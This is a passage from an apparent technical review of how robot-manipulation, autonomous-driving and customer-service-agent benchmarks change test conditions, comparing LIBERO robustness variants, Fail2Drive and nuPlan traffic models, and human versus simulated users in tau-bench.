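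The recordings came from the same automated pipeline as the LIBERO-Plus test, so that test had become largely in-distribution for the policy. Training had raised success with changed cameras to 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus, but under *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s fixed camera offsets the policy averaged 9.6%, against 13.8% for its counterpart. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, whereas *LIBERO-Pro2.0* can also shift the cameras relative to one another, so the policy may have learned to handle only the kind of camera change found in LIBERO-Plus.

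Although the averages were equal, success with the receiving object in a new pose was about 50% with the extra training and 34% without it. Small losses on other shifts cancelled this gain. The test could not detect an improvement on several shifts because both policies failed almost every time (as with delays) or nearly always succeeded (as with a new tabletop texture).

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested whether robustness learned on some tasks carries over to others. It used five kinds of change, each in a static and a runtime form. For each of these ten combinations, it recorded ten demonstrations on each of eight training tasks, 800 in all. It then trained π0.5 further on these and 800 ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, and tested it on the eight test tasks with the same five kinds of change.

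| Kind of change | π0.5 before | π0.5 after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Robot's pose | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Camera position | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Target's pose | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Receiving object's pose | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% | 22.2 |

Most of the average gain comes from obstacles. Without them, the average rises only from about 55% to 64%. A policy that has practised with obstacles succeeds 96.3% of the time, so π0.5 failed earlier because of its training, not because the tasks were impossible. One detour, such as lifting the object higher, may work in many tasks, while a moved camera requires the policy to relearn how image positions correspond to arm movements. Even after the training, π0.5 succeeded only 20.8% of the time with moved cameras, far below the 57.1% of Cosmos Policy, which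 had no such training.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes the test tasks as unseen, but only their altered versions were. The 800 ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight test tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to handle an obstacle in one task and apply that skill in another task it already knows. The experiment did not include a policy trained only on the ordinary demonstrations, so it cannot show how much of the smaller gains came from extra practice on the test tasks.

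### Two changes at once

In a real workplace, the light may change on the same day that someone bumps the camera. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If the changes don't interact, each multiplies the success rate by its own factor, so

s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀.

A policy with 95% success normally and 76% under either change should then reach about 61% under both. Fei and colleagues measured the interaction as a covariance, which is negative exactly when success under both changes (s₁₁) is lower than predicted. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on six kinds of change, alone and in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each. The covariances were consistently negative, so paired changes did more damage than their separate effects predict. Pairs such as new lighting with image noise can't make a task physically impossible, so this is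 fairly good evidence of a weakness in the policy, though only in this one.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports much larger losses. It compares the success rate under combined shifts with the rate under the most harmful single shift. It notes that a lower rate under combined shifts doesn't prove that the shifts interact, because independent failures also add up. Some of its results are far too low for independent failures to explain, and others are strangely high.

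| Shift | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fit between object and container | 69.6% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| New object colour | 94.2% | 92.5% | 86.7% | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| Changed fit and new colour | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 12.9% |
| Receiving area blocked | 17.6% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 17.6% | 21.4% |
| Arm knocked out of position | 62.9% | 78.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
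| Area blocked and arm displaced | 60.0% | 73.8% | 67.5% | 73.8% | 80.8% |

When the fit and colour both change, the product rule predicts success rates of 68% to 89%, but all five policies succeed in roughly one episode out of eight. The same happens in the two other combinations that include the changed fit. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as a collapse of robustness. But there are eight test tasks, and the success rates look like those of policies that nearly always complete one task and almost never complete the other seven. Five differently built policies would be unlikely to reach the same rate through separate weaknesses. A more natural explanation is that most of the combined tasks were impossible or wrongly set up.

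The paper reports no check that rules this out. Its 1,648 reviewed cases are all single shifts (40 tasks × 42 shifts = 1,680, minus the invalid cases), and it describes no such review for combinations. The results do not quite prove impossibility. They are consistent with 30 episodes per task, or 240 in total, in which case the highest count, 31 successes, must include at least one from a second task. Success counts for each task, or one human demonstration of each combined task, would largely settle whether the combined tasks are possible.

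The last three rows of the table are another reason for doubt. Every policy succeeded about 20% of the time when the receiving area was blocked, but 60% to 81% of the time when the arm was also out of position. A second disturbance should not make the task easier, so the blocking object may have failed to appear in the combined runs, or may not have stayed. Until someone checks the combined scenes, Fei and colleagues' smaller but better-controlled effect is safer evidence that combined changes do extra harm.

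### A reasoning model that learned without demonstrations

The policies discussed so far learned mainly by imitation. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, on LIBERO with reinforcement learning alone. In each round, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and outputs the gripper's next movement. Conventional software converts this movement into joint angles and moves the arm.

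The model earns a reward only if it completes the task. The training algorithm compares eight episodes with the same task and starting state, and makes the reasoning and actions of the successful ones more likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. The original model succeeded in about 2% of episodes on three of the suites and 0.4% on Long. At those rates, roughly 15% of groups of eight would contain a success on the three suites, but only 3% on Long. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the model on only the other three suites at first. It then completed 39.0% of Long episodes, and they added Long to the training.

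Overall success on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares the trained model with π0.5, including on four of the LIBERO-PRO changes.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |

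π0.5 is better whenever the movement from its demonstrations still works, and much worse when the task calls for a new one. The reasoning model loses 17 points or less on each change. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly alters what the cameras see, the two lose about the same, 11.2 points for π0.5 and 12.2 for the reasoning model, so π0.5 stays well ahead there. The reasoning model is also sensitive to the robot's starting pose, which costs it 36.5 points.

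Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the task, rather than imitating demonstrations, may explain the difference. The model clearly relies on reasoning, since its success on standard LIBERO fell to 21.9% when they set it to think briefly. But the two policies also differ in network, training method and how they control the arm, and the π0.5 scores come from other papers. Training the same model on demonstrations and testing it under the same changes would isolate the effect of the training method.

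The team then trained the model on two tasks in a second simulator, picking up an object and pushing blocks into a row, and tried both tasks on a real two-armed robot that had appeared in neither simulator. The model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points). The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7, and the original model in none. The 7 successes are stronger evidence of generalization, because both the tasks and the robot were new to that version, whereas the final model had practised both tasks in simulation. The final model is slow, reasoning for about 4.3 seconds per movement even on very fast hardware, and its success depends heavily on how well the prompt describes the robot.

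## Changing scenarios and traffic in driving tests

Unlike a robot arm, which usually works alone, a car shares the road with drivers who respond to it. Researchers can change a driving test by putting something unfamiliar on the road or by replacing the program that drives the surrounding cars, much as a tester can replace the simulated customer that a conversational agent talks to.

### The same road with one change

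The standard benchmarks for CARLA, a simulator that many driving researchers use, test agents on the same kinds of scenario they trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 new classes of scenario and forbids training on them. It has 200 short routes, arranged in 100 pairs. The two routes in a pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains an ordinary CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing the pedestrian with a pig.

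Let aᵢ and bᵢ be an agent's scores on the ordinary and changed routes of pair i. The gap is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all pairs. A sharp bend or busy junction affects both scores in a pair, so its effect largely cancels out. If the routes were unrelated, its effect could be mistaken for that of the new scenario.

Pairing each changed route with its ordinary version also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose an agent passes 85 of 100 ordinary routes and 58 of the changed ones, and never passes a changed route if it failed the ordinary version. The standard error of the difference in pass rates is then about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for two unrelated sets of 100 routes.

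The team tested seven agents that had learned to drive, running each three times. The last row of the table is a rule-based program.

| Agent | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
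| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned agents had an average relative drop of 22.8%, or 15.0 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate of the seven on ordinary routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones.

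The size of the drop depends on what the agent has to do. The next table shows the relative change in the harmonic mean of success rate and driving score, averaged over the four agents that did best on ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

| Correct response | Example of a change | Average change in score |
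|---|---|---|
| Drive on as usual | Construction site in the opposite lane | −4.4% |
| Slow down or stop | Animal instead of a pedestrian | −7.2% |
| Steer around something | Parked car at an odd angle | −33.6% |
| Do something new | Wait at a completely blocked road | −53.6% |

Relative changes mean little for weak agents. UniAD's score on the routes that require steering around something rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

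### Can anyone drive the changed routes?

Pairing removes differences between locations but not the difficulty that the change itself adds. To check that the new routes are possible, Gerstenecker and colleagues ran PDMLite, a rule-based expert that reads the exact state of the simulator. Its combined score fell only from 96.3 to 94.6. The team had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios, so the small drop is not evidence that hand-written rules generalize better than neural networks. Like the arm trained on wet apples in the earlier example, the expert shows how well a driver prepared for the changed conditions can do.

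The expert receives exact positions, so its score doesn't prove that every obstacle is recognizable from a camera. But PlanT 2.0, which had the largest relative drop in success, also receives exact positions, so poor vision cannot explain its failures.

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from changes that leave the manoeuvre as easy as before. In CARLA, a construction site that blocks a lane has a large warning sign and a row of traffic cones. Removing the cones but leaving the sign reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. Removing the sign instead reduced TransFuser++'s score from 33.15 to 0, but SimLingo's only from 75.74 to 56.12. The agents seem to have learned different cues for the same lane change.

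One test puts a wall across the road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes it. The four strongest agents all scored about 100 on the ordinary routes and 0 on the routes with a wall. In four of the five cases, the wall shows a full-size picture of a road, and SimLingo planned a path into the picture and identified a car in it. But the agents also failed in the case without a picture, so the picture can't fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ failed too, although its lidar measures the distance to the wall regardless of how the wall looks.

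The ordinary partner of a wall route contains no obstacle. The drop from 100 to 0 therefore combines the effects of an unfamiliar object and the need to stop and wait, which training never required because every obstacle there was passable. The same is true of roads that trucks or hay bales block completely, and of pedestrians walking along the lane. These make up three of the four scenario classes that require new behaviour, so pairing controls for the least in the category with the largest drop. Driving into a wall is a serious fault in any case, but measuring how much of the failure comes from the wall's unfamiliar look would take a partner route with a familiar obstacle that also requires a full stop.

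Developers have already used Fail2Drive to improve a system. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added separate programs for merging, passing obstacles and obeying traffic rules to existing driving models. Coding agents revised these programs using records of test drives, including drives on Fail2Drive, so the system's scores on Fail2Drive no longer measure performance on unseen scenarios, even though the models' weights stayed fixed. Huang and colleagues kept another benchmark, Longest6, out of development. On it, a model called AutoMoT had a driving score of 25 alone and 36, 44 and 52 with successive versions of the system. This is good evidence of a general improvement, though Longest6 tests simpler driving and lacks the unusual obstacles of Fail2Drive.

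### An expert that always drives the same way

An earlier study by the Fail2Drive team helps explain why PlanT 2.0 depends on cones. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained the agent to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, on about 500,000 recorded samples. Because the agent's input is a list of objects, they could move or delete one object and see how the planned path changed.

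PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve when a construction site was moved into the opposite lane or to the roadside, although its own lane was clear. When the cones were deleted, it planned to drive straight into the site. Fail2Drive later confirmed this fault in full drives, where PlanT 2.0 also swerved for a harmless mailbox standing on the centre line, much as a cone might.

PlanT 2.0's lane changes were just as rigid. The expert driver, PDM-Lite, changes lanes along nearly the same curve each time, so its recordings contain little variety. PlanT 2.0 planned a good path around an obstacle from a moderate distance. When the team placed the car closer, the agent didn't make the turn any steeper, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. An agent can't tell from the recordings whether it should steer enough to clear the obstacle or repeat the usual curve, because both give the same path whenever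 the expert is driving. More recordings of the same expert would not help unless they included different starting distances and different ways of changing lanes.

The study also tested the effect of a familiar map. The agent scored 28.6 on long routes through CARLA's Town 13 when its training data included that town, and 13.4 when it didn't. Part of the drop may come from less varied training, because Town 13 supplied almost 40% of the data and the team replaced it with repeated samples from elsewhere. All the Fail2Drive routes are also in Town 13, so PlanT 2.0's scores on both routes of each pair may be higher than they would be in a new town.

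### The Intelligent Driver Model

Fail2Drive does not change the ordinary traffic. Tests that replace the traffic mostly use nuPlan, a benchmark with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It tests planners, which are programs that receive the positions of nearby objects and choose the car's path. Each test starts from a recorded scene and runs for 15 seconds. The score, from 0 to 100, combines progress, comfort and distance from danger, and is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

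The simplest traffic for such a test is a replay, in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. nuPlan's standard alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule that Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It sets each car's acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would drive on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* depends on a minimum distance s₀, a following time T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes when s falls well below s\*.

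With a = b = 2 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, a car driving at 10 m/s, 40 m behind another at the same speed, has a desired gap of 17 m and accelerates at 1.2 m/s². The tested car, also at 10 m/s, then moves over from the next lane and ends up 8.5 m ahead. The formula did not include it while it was in the other lane, so the gap s suddenly drops from 40 m to 8.5 m and the acceleration falls to −6.4 m/s², which is emergency braking.

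A planner can exploit this rule by forcing its way into small gaps, because the car behind always brakes instead of closing the gap. In other situations the rule makes a planner look worse than it is. An IDM car makes no room for a car beside it, and at a junction it may follow the centre of its lane into the tested car's path. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes how only vehicles use IDM in nuPlan, while pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all.

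### Two new kinds of traffic, two different results

Two studies from autumn 2025 replaced IDM with neural networks trained on recorded traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into plausible paths. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) used SMART, which predicts each car's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

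The table shows scores on nuPlan's hard test. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that proposes several paths along the lane using speeds from IDM, simulates each one, and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned component to PDM-Closed. PlanTF, Diffusion Planner and GC-PGP learned by imitating human drivers, and CaRL learned through reinforcement learning in IDM traffic. The first row is the recorded human drive, replayed without any reaction to the traffic.

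| Planner | IDM → nuPlan-R traffic | IDM → SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human drive, replayed | 68.80 → 85.85 | 69 → 64 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 → 67.33 | 76 → 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.07 → 67.44 | 76 → 72 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 → 73.41 | 59 → 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 → 75.70 | 68 → 63 |
| GC-PGP | 42.80 → 46.13 | 43 → 41 |
| CaRL | – | 85 → 82 |

With nuPlan-R's traffic, the learned planner PlanTF overtakes the rule-based PDM-Closed. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simple behaviour and that learned planners handle realistic traffic better. With SMART traffic, almost every score falls, and PDM-Closed stays 16 points ahead of PlanTF. The two studies' scores with IDM traffic agree to within about 1.5 points, so differences in set-up can't explain the conflicting results, and the two learned traffic models must behave very differently.

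The choice of scenarios also makes the reversal more likely. For each scenario type, the hard test keeps the 20 of 100 scenarios on which PDM-Closed scored lowest. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against any planner that fails in different scenarios. On nuPlan-R's random test, PDM-Closed still leads PlanTF by 90.62 to 84.98, although the new traffic cuts its lead from about 13 points to 6.

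Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic overestimates how well planners drive and distorts their ranking. Their scores only weakly support the claim about ranking, because switching to SMART reversed the order of just two neighbouring pairs among the 13 planners on the hard test (GameFormer with Diffusion Planner, and the IDM planner with PlanTF). On the claim of overestimation, the lower scores show that SMART traffic is harder, but not that it is more realistic. The replayed human drive also lost five points, though the human had driven the same scenes on a real road.

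The averages hide large gains and losses in particular types of scene. On the broader Val14 test of 1,090 scenarios, switching from IDM to SMART traffic lowered PlanTF's score by 34.6 points in scenes where it follows another car and raised it by 11.7 in scenes where it starts a right turn. A planner that itself uses IDM gained 9.2 points in lane changes and 12.1 at pick-up and drop-off zones. SMART cars react to vehicles in other lanes, so they avoid some collisions that IDM traffic causes. Planners therefore score too high with IDM traffic in some scenes and too low in others, as IDM's formula would suggest.

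### Traffic that stays close to the recording

Comparing nuPlan-R with plain replay suggests why the learned planners gain in nuPlan-R but not with SMART. The replay scores in the next table come from other papers. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) reports the human drive's score on the hard test, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports the two planners' scores on that test, and *MDG* (2025) reports the planners' scores on the random test.

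| Test | Driver | Plain replay | nuPlan-R traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Human drive, replayed | 85.96 | 85.85 | 68.80 |
| Hard | Diffusion Planner | 75.99 | 75.70 | 68.83 |
| Hard | PDM-Closed | 65.08 | 67.33 | 75.19 |
| Random | PlanTF | 85.62 | 84.98 | 78.86 |
| Random | PDM-Closed | 90.05 | 90.62 | 91.64 |

In every row, the nuPlan-R score is within 2.3 points of the replay score. Diffusion Planner already beats PDM-Closed on the hard test when the other cars don't react, so its lead in nuPlan-R may not be due to better interaction.

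The design of nuPlan-R makes this plausible. It simulates only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest replay the recording. It picks them by a score,

I = w_d · exp(−d/d₀) + w_v · |v_rel|/v_max + w_h · (1 − |cos Δθ|),

where d is the distance to the tested car, v_rel the difference in speed, v_max the largest such difference in the scene and Δθ the difference in direction. The constant d₀ sets how quickly distance reduces the score, and the w's are weights. Cars that are near, moving at a very different speed or crossing the tested car's path score highest. Even these cars come from a model trained to resemble recordings.

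Planners trained by imitation have an advantage in such traffic because they learned from recordings in which the other cars responded to a human driver. Traffic close to a recording is therefore in-distribution for them, while IDM traffic is not. *CaRL* (2025) makes this point about replay, noting that imitation planners scored between 85 and 90 on Val14 in replay but had trouble adapting to IDM. PlanTF's 13-point gain may therefore come mostly from removing a distribution shift.

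That would be a fair advantage if real traffic behaved like the simulated cars, since a planner should do well in the conditions it trained for. But near-replay traffic can also behave unrealistically. If the human driver in the recording sped up but the tested car waits, a car that follows the recording may drive into the tested car or leave it a gap that a real driver would have closed.

### Does the score reward imitation?

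A different objection is that the score can penalize safe driving. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) call a measure "log-coupled" if it depends on the recorded human drive. One example is a rule that counts a violation whenever the car is more than 2.4 m from where the human was at that moment. A car that safely uses another lane therefore scores lower than the human drive, which scores 100 by definition.

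Let c be a driver's score on a rule and w the rule's weight. The difference between the total scores of the human, H, and a planner, π, is

C(H) − C(π) = Σ w · (100 − c(π)) + Σ w · (c(H) − c(π)),

where the first sum covers the log-coupled rules and the second covers all the others. The first sum can only count against the planner, however well it drives.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their own planner, W-SQP, in 150 recorded scenes with 25 rules. It scored 10.1 points below the human drive on the two log-coupled rules but only 0.04 points below on 16 safety and traffic rules. When all the rules were averaged together, W-SQP scored lower than the human drive in 44 scenes and higher in 32. On the safety and traffic rules alone, it scored lower in 30 and higher in 34. A planner modelled on PDM-Closed also scored much further below the human drive on the log-coupled rules (32.1 points)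 than on the safety and traffic rules (2.2 points). W-SQP still left the drivable surface and exceeded the speed limit more often than the human did.

The paper argues that log-coupled measures partly explain the score changes in nuPlan-R and *When Planners Meet Reality*. As simulated cars react more, the recorded drive becomes harder to follow, so any rule tied to it will count more violations. The argument is sound for scores that contain such rules, but the paper's own audit found none in nuPlan's closed-loop score, which both studies used. All the paper's experiments also ran in IDM traffic, so they did not test the effect of changing the traffic model.

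The objection applies more to nuPlan-R's traffic than to its score. If the surrounding cars behave almost as they did around the human driver, a planner that drives like that human will have fewer conflicts with them, even when no scoring rule uses the recording.

### What would make the new traffic a better judge?

Both studies show that their traffic resembles recordings more closely than IDM traffic does. Over eight seconds, SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions, compared with 9.60 m for IDM cars. SMART gets 0.76 and IDM 0.62 on a realism score from a competition run by the self-driving company Waymo. nuPlan-R's cars have near-misses about as often as real cars do and take almost as wide a variety of paths.

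However, plain replay would match the recordings perfectly without responding to anything the tested car does. Resemblance to recordings is therefore weak evidence that a simulated driver will react correctly when the tested car does something the human didn't do. The rate of collisions between the tested car and the surrounding traffic is a more relevant measure. It was 1.45% in nuPlan-R, lower than the 2.33% with IDM, but plain replay had almost the same rate as nuPlan-R, 1.53%.

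A planner could also overfit to the new traffic. Every half second, SMART picks the single most probable movement for each car, so the same driving always gets the same response. CaRL trained in IDM traffic and may depend on it. In lane changes through dense traffic, it scored 66 with IDM and 29 with SMART. But this test had only ten scenarios at that density, many of the lane changes were close to impossible, and PlanTF, which had not trained with IDM, also fell from 74 to 42. Training CaRL with SMART cars and repeating the test would show how much of its drop came from its training traffic.

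A direct test of a traffic model would use recorded cut-ins that the model was not trained on, and compare how hard the simulated car behind brakes with how hard the real car braked. Neither study reports such a test. For now, results in several kinds of traffic are more informative than results in one, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses replay, IDM and SMART. CaRL leads the hard test in both IDM and SMART traffic. The order of PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner is less certain, because PDM-Closed is ahead with IDM and SMART but behind with replay and nuPlan-R.

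## Replacing the simulated user

In a test of a customer-service agent, the customer responds to what the agent does, just as the cars around a tested planner respond to the planner. A language model plays the customer in most of these tests, because hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive. Researchers can check how much the score depends on that model by replacing it with another model or a person while keeping the tasks and the agent the same.

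### How τ-bench works

τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe the procedure, which has four steps.

1. The user simulator receives written instructions. In one task, the customer wants to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, have any price difference put on a gift card, and know how much money will come back.
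2. The agent does not see these instructions. It has the shop's rules and a set of tools, which are functions that look up or change records in the shop's database.
3. The customer and the agent exchange messages, and the agent calls tools, until the conversation ends.
4. A program compares the final database with the single correct version. It also searches the agent's messages for any required information, here the refund. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass.

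Scoring requires no human judge, but if the customer forgets one of the requests, the final database is wrong and the agent fails. In the Markov decision process, the customer is part of the dynamics, because the next message the agent receives depends on how the customer reacts to the agent's last one.

### Other models as the customer

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and had each of four models play the customer in all the shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the gap between the lowest and the highest is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

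Sonnet 4.5 may be better at conveying what the customer wants. It is also newer than τ-bench, so its training data may have included the tasks, in which case it could steer the agent towards the right outcome. Either way, a developer could add almost nine points to an agent's score by changing only the user simulator, so scores obtained with different simulators are not comparable.

### People as the customer

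The same team recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The team first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level. Each participant received the instructions for four of these 18 tasks and played the customer in conversations with the GPT-4o agent.

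To compare the results with people and with the simulator, the study adapts a measure called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − mᵢ|.

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level i, mᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error is zero only if the two success rates match at every level.

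The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% of the time with the simulated customer. The simulated average was 50.0% because the sample had equally many tasks at each level of success with the simulator. The two averages are less than five points apart, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) is 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average but not in the ECE. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

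Some of the underestimate on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, like the one that inflates the score of the best of a hundred equally good agents. A task with a true success rate of 20% still fails in all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks with no success in five runs would have an average true rate of 1/7, or 14%, and tasks with three successes would average 4/7, or 57%. New runs with the same simulator would then have produced some successes on the hardest tasks too. By this estimate, luck explains nearly half of the underestimate at the 0% level but very little of the overestimate at the 60% level. With only three tasks per level, one unusual task could also distort the result.

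The results differed by group. The rows for other countries include only people aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The gap between the two US groups remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

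It is less clear that dialect itself causes the gap. All the Standard American English speakers in the study were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the comparison cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite. The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with African American Vernacular English speakers, compared with 25.2% for Standard American English speakers, which would fit an agent that misreads what the former write.

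Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of these human mistakes may not occur in real use, because a participant can misread the instructions or skip a request, whereas a real customer already knows what they want. The figure of 45.2% therefore reflects how carefully participants followed their instructions as well as the agent's skill.

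### 451 people and 31 simulators

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task once. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers.

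Their User-Sim Index rates how closely a simulator resembles people, from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six scores:

- *Communication style*, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- *Information pattern*, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early.
- *Clarification*, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- *Reaction to errors*, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
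- *Outcome calibration*, which is 100 · (1 − ECE), with the ECE as a fraction.
- *Evaluation*, meaning how well the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.

Each of the first four scores averages several measurements. If a feature has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 · 2 · 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48.

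The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. People had 92.7 when the team compared the three groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
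| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

About two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall comes from style and evaluation, and very little from outcomes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes much less like a person, yet its success rates across difficulty levels match people's as closely as one group of people matches another. Outcome calibration is more useful than the whole index for judging whether a benchmark score would hold with human customers.

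The human column also gives a baseline that the earlier study lacks. Two groups of people differ from each other by an ECE of about 8 points, so a simulator with an ECE of 10 is close to the practical limit. Zhou and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by the agent's average success with all 31 simulators, which depends much less on luck than five runs with a single simulator.

The study describes the simulators as an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% in the best case. Differences in how people and simulators behave make this description plausible. Of the messages people sent, 29.0% were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote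 complete, courteous sentences and finished in three.

Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human had the opposite effect, lowering the agent's success below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. That seems right, since one of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

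The survey also casts doubt on the database check. Of the conversations that τ-bench marks as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marks as successes, people judged 33% failed or only partly successful. Neither judgement is fully reliable. Customers cannot see the database, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, while the database check may reject a reasonable solution because it accepts only one final state.

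### Easy mode or errors in both directions?

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. "Easy mode" describes an average over tasks, and in both studies agents score higher on average with the simulator than with people: 50.0% against 45.2% in one, and up to 77.8% against 63.6% in the other. The errors in both directions appear only when Seshadri and colleagues break the result down by difficulty.

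The study's choice of tasks also makes the underestimates more visible. A sixth of the tasks had a simulated success rate of 0%, so the simulator could not have overestimated success on them. The complete set of shop tasks is easier on average, and the study found that the simulator overestimated success on easy tasks for young participants in every group. An average over the complete set would therefore probably make the simulator look more lenient.

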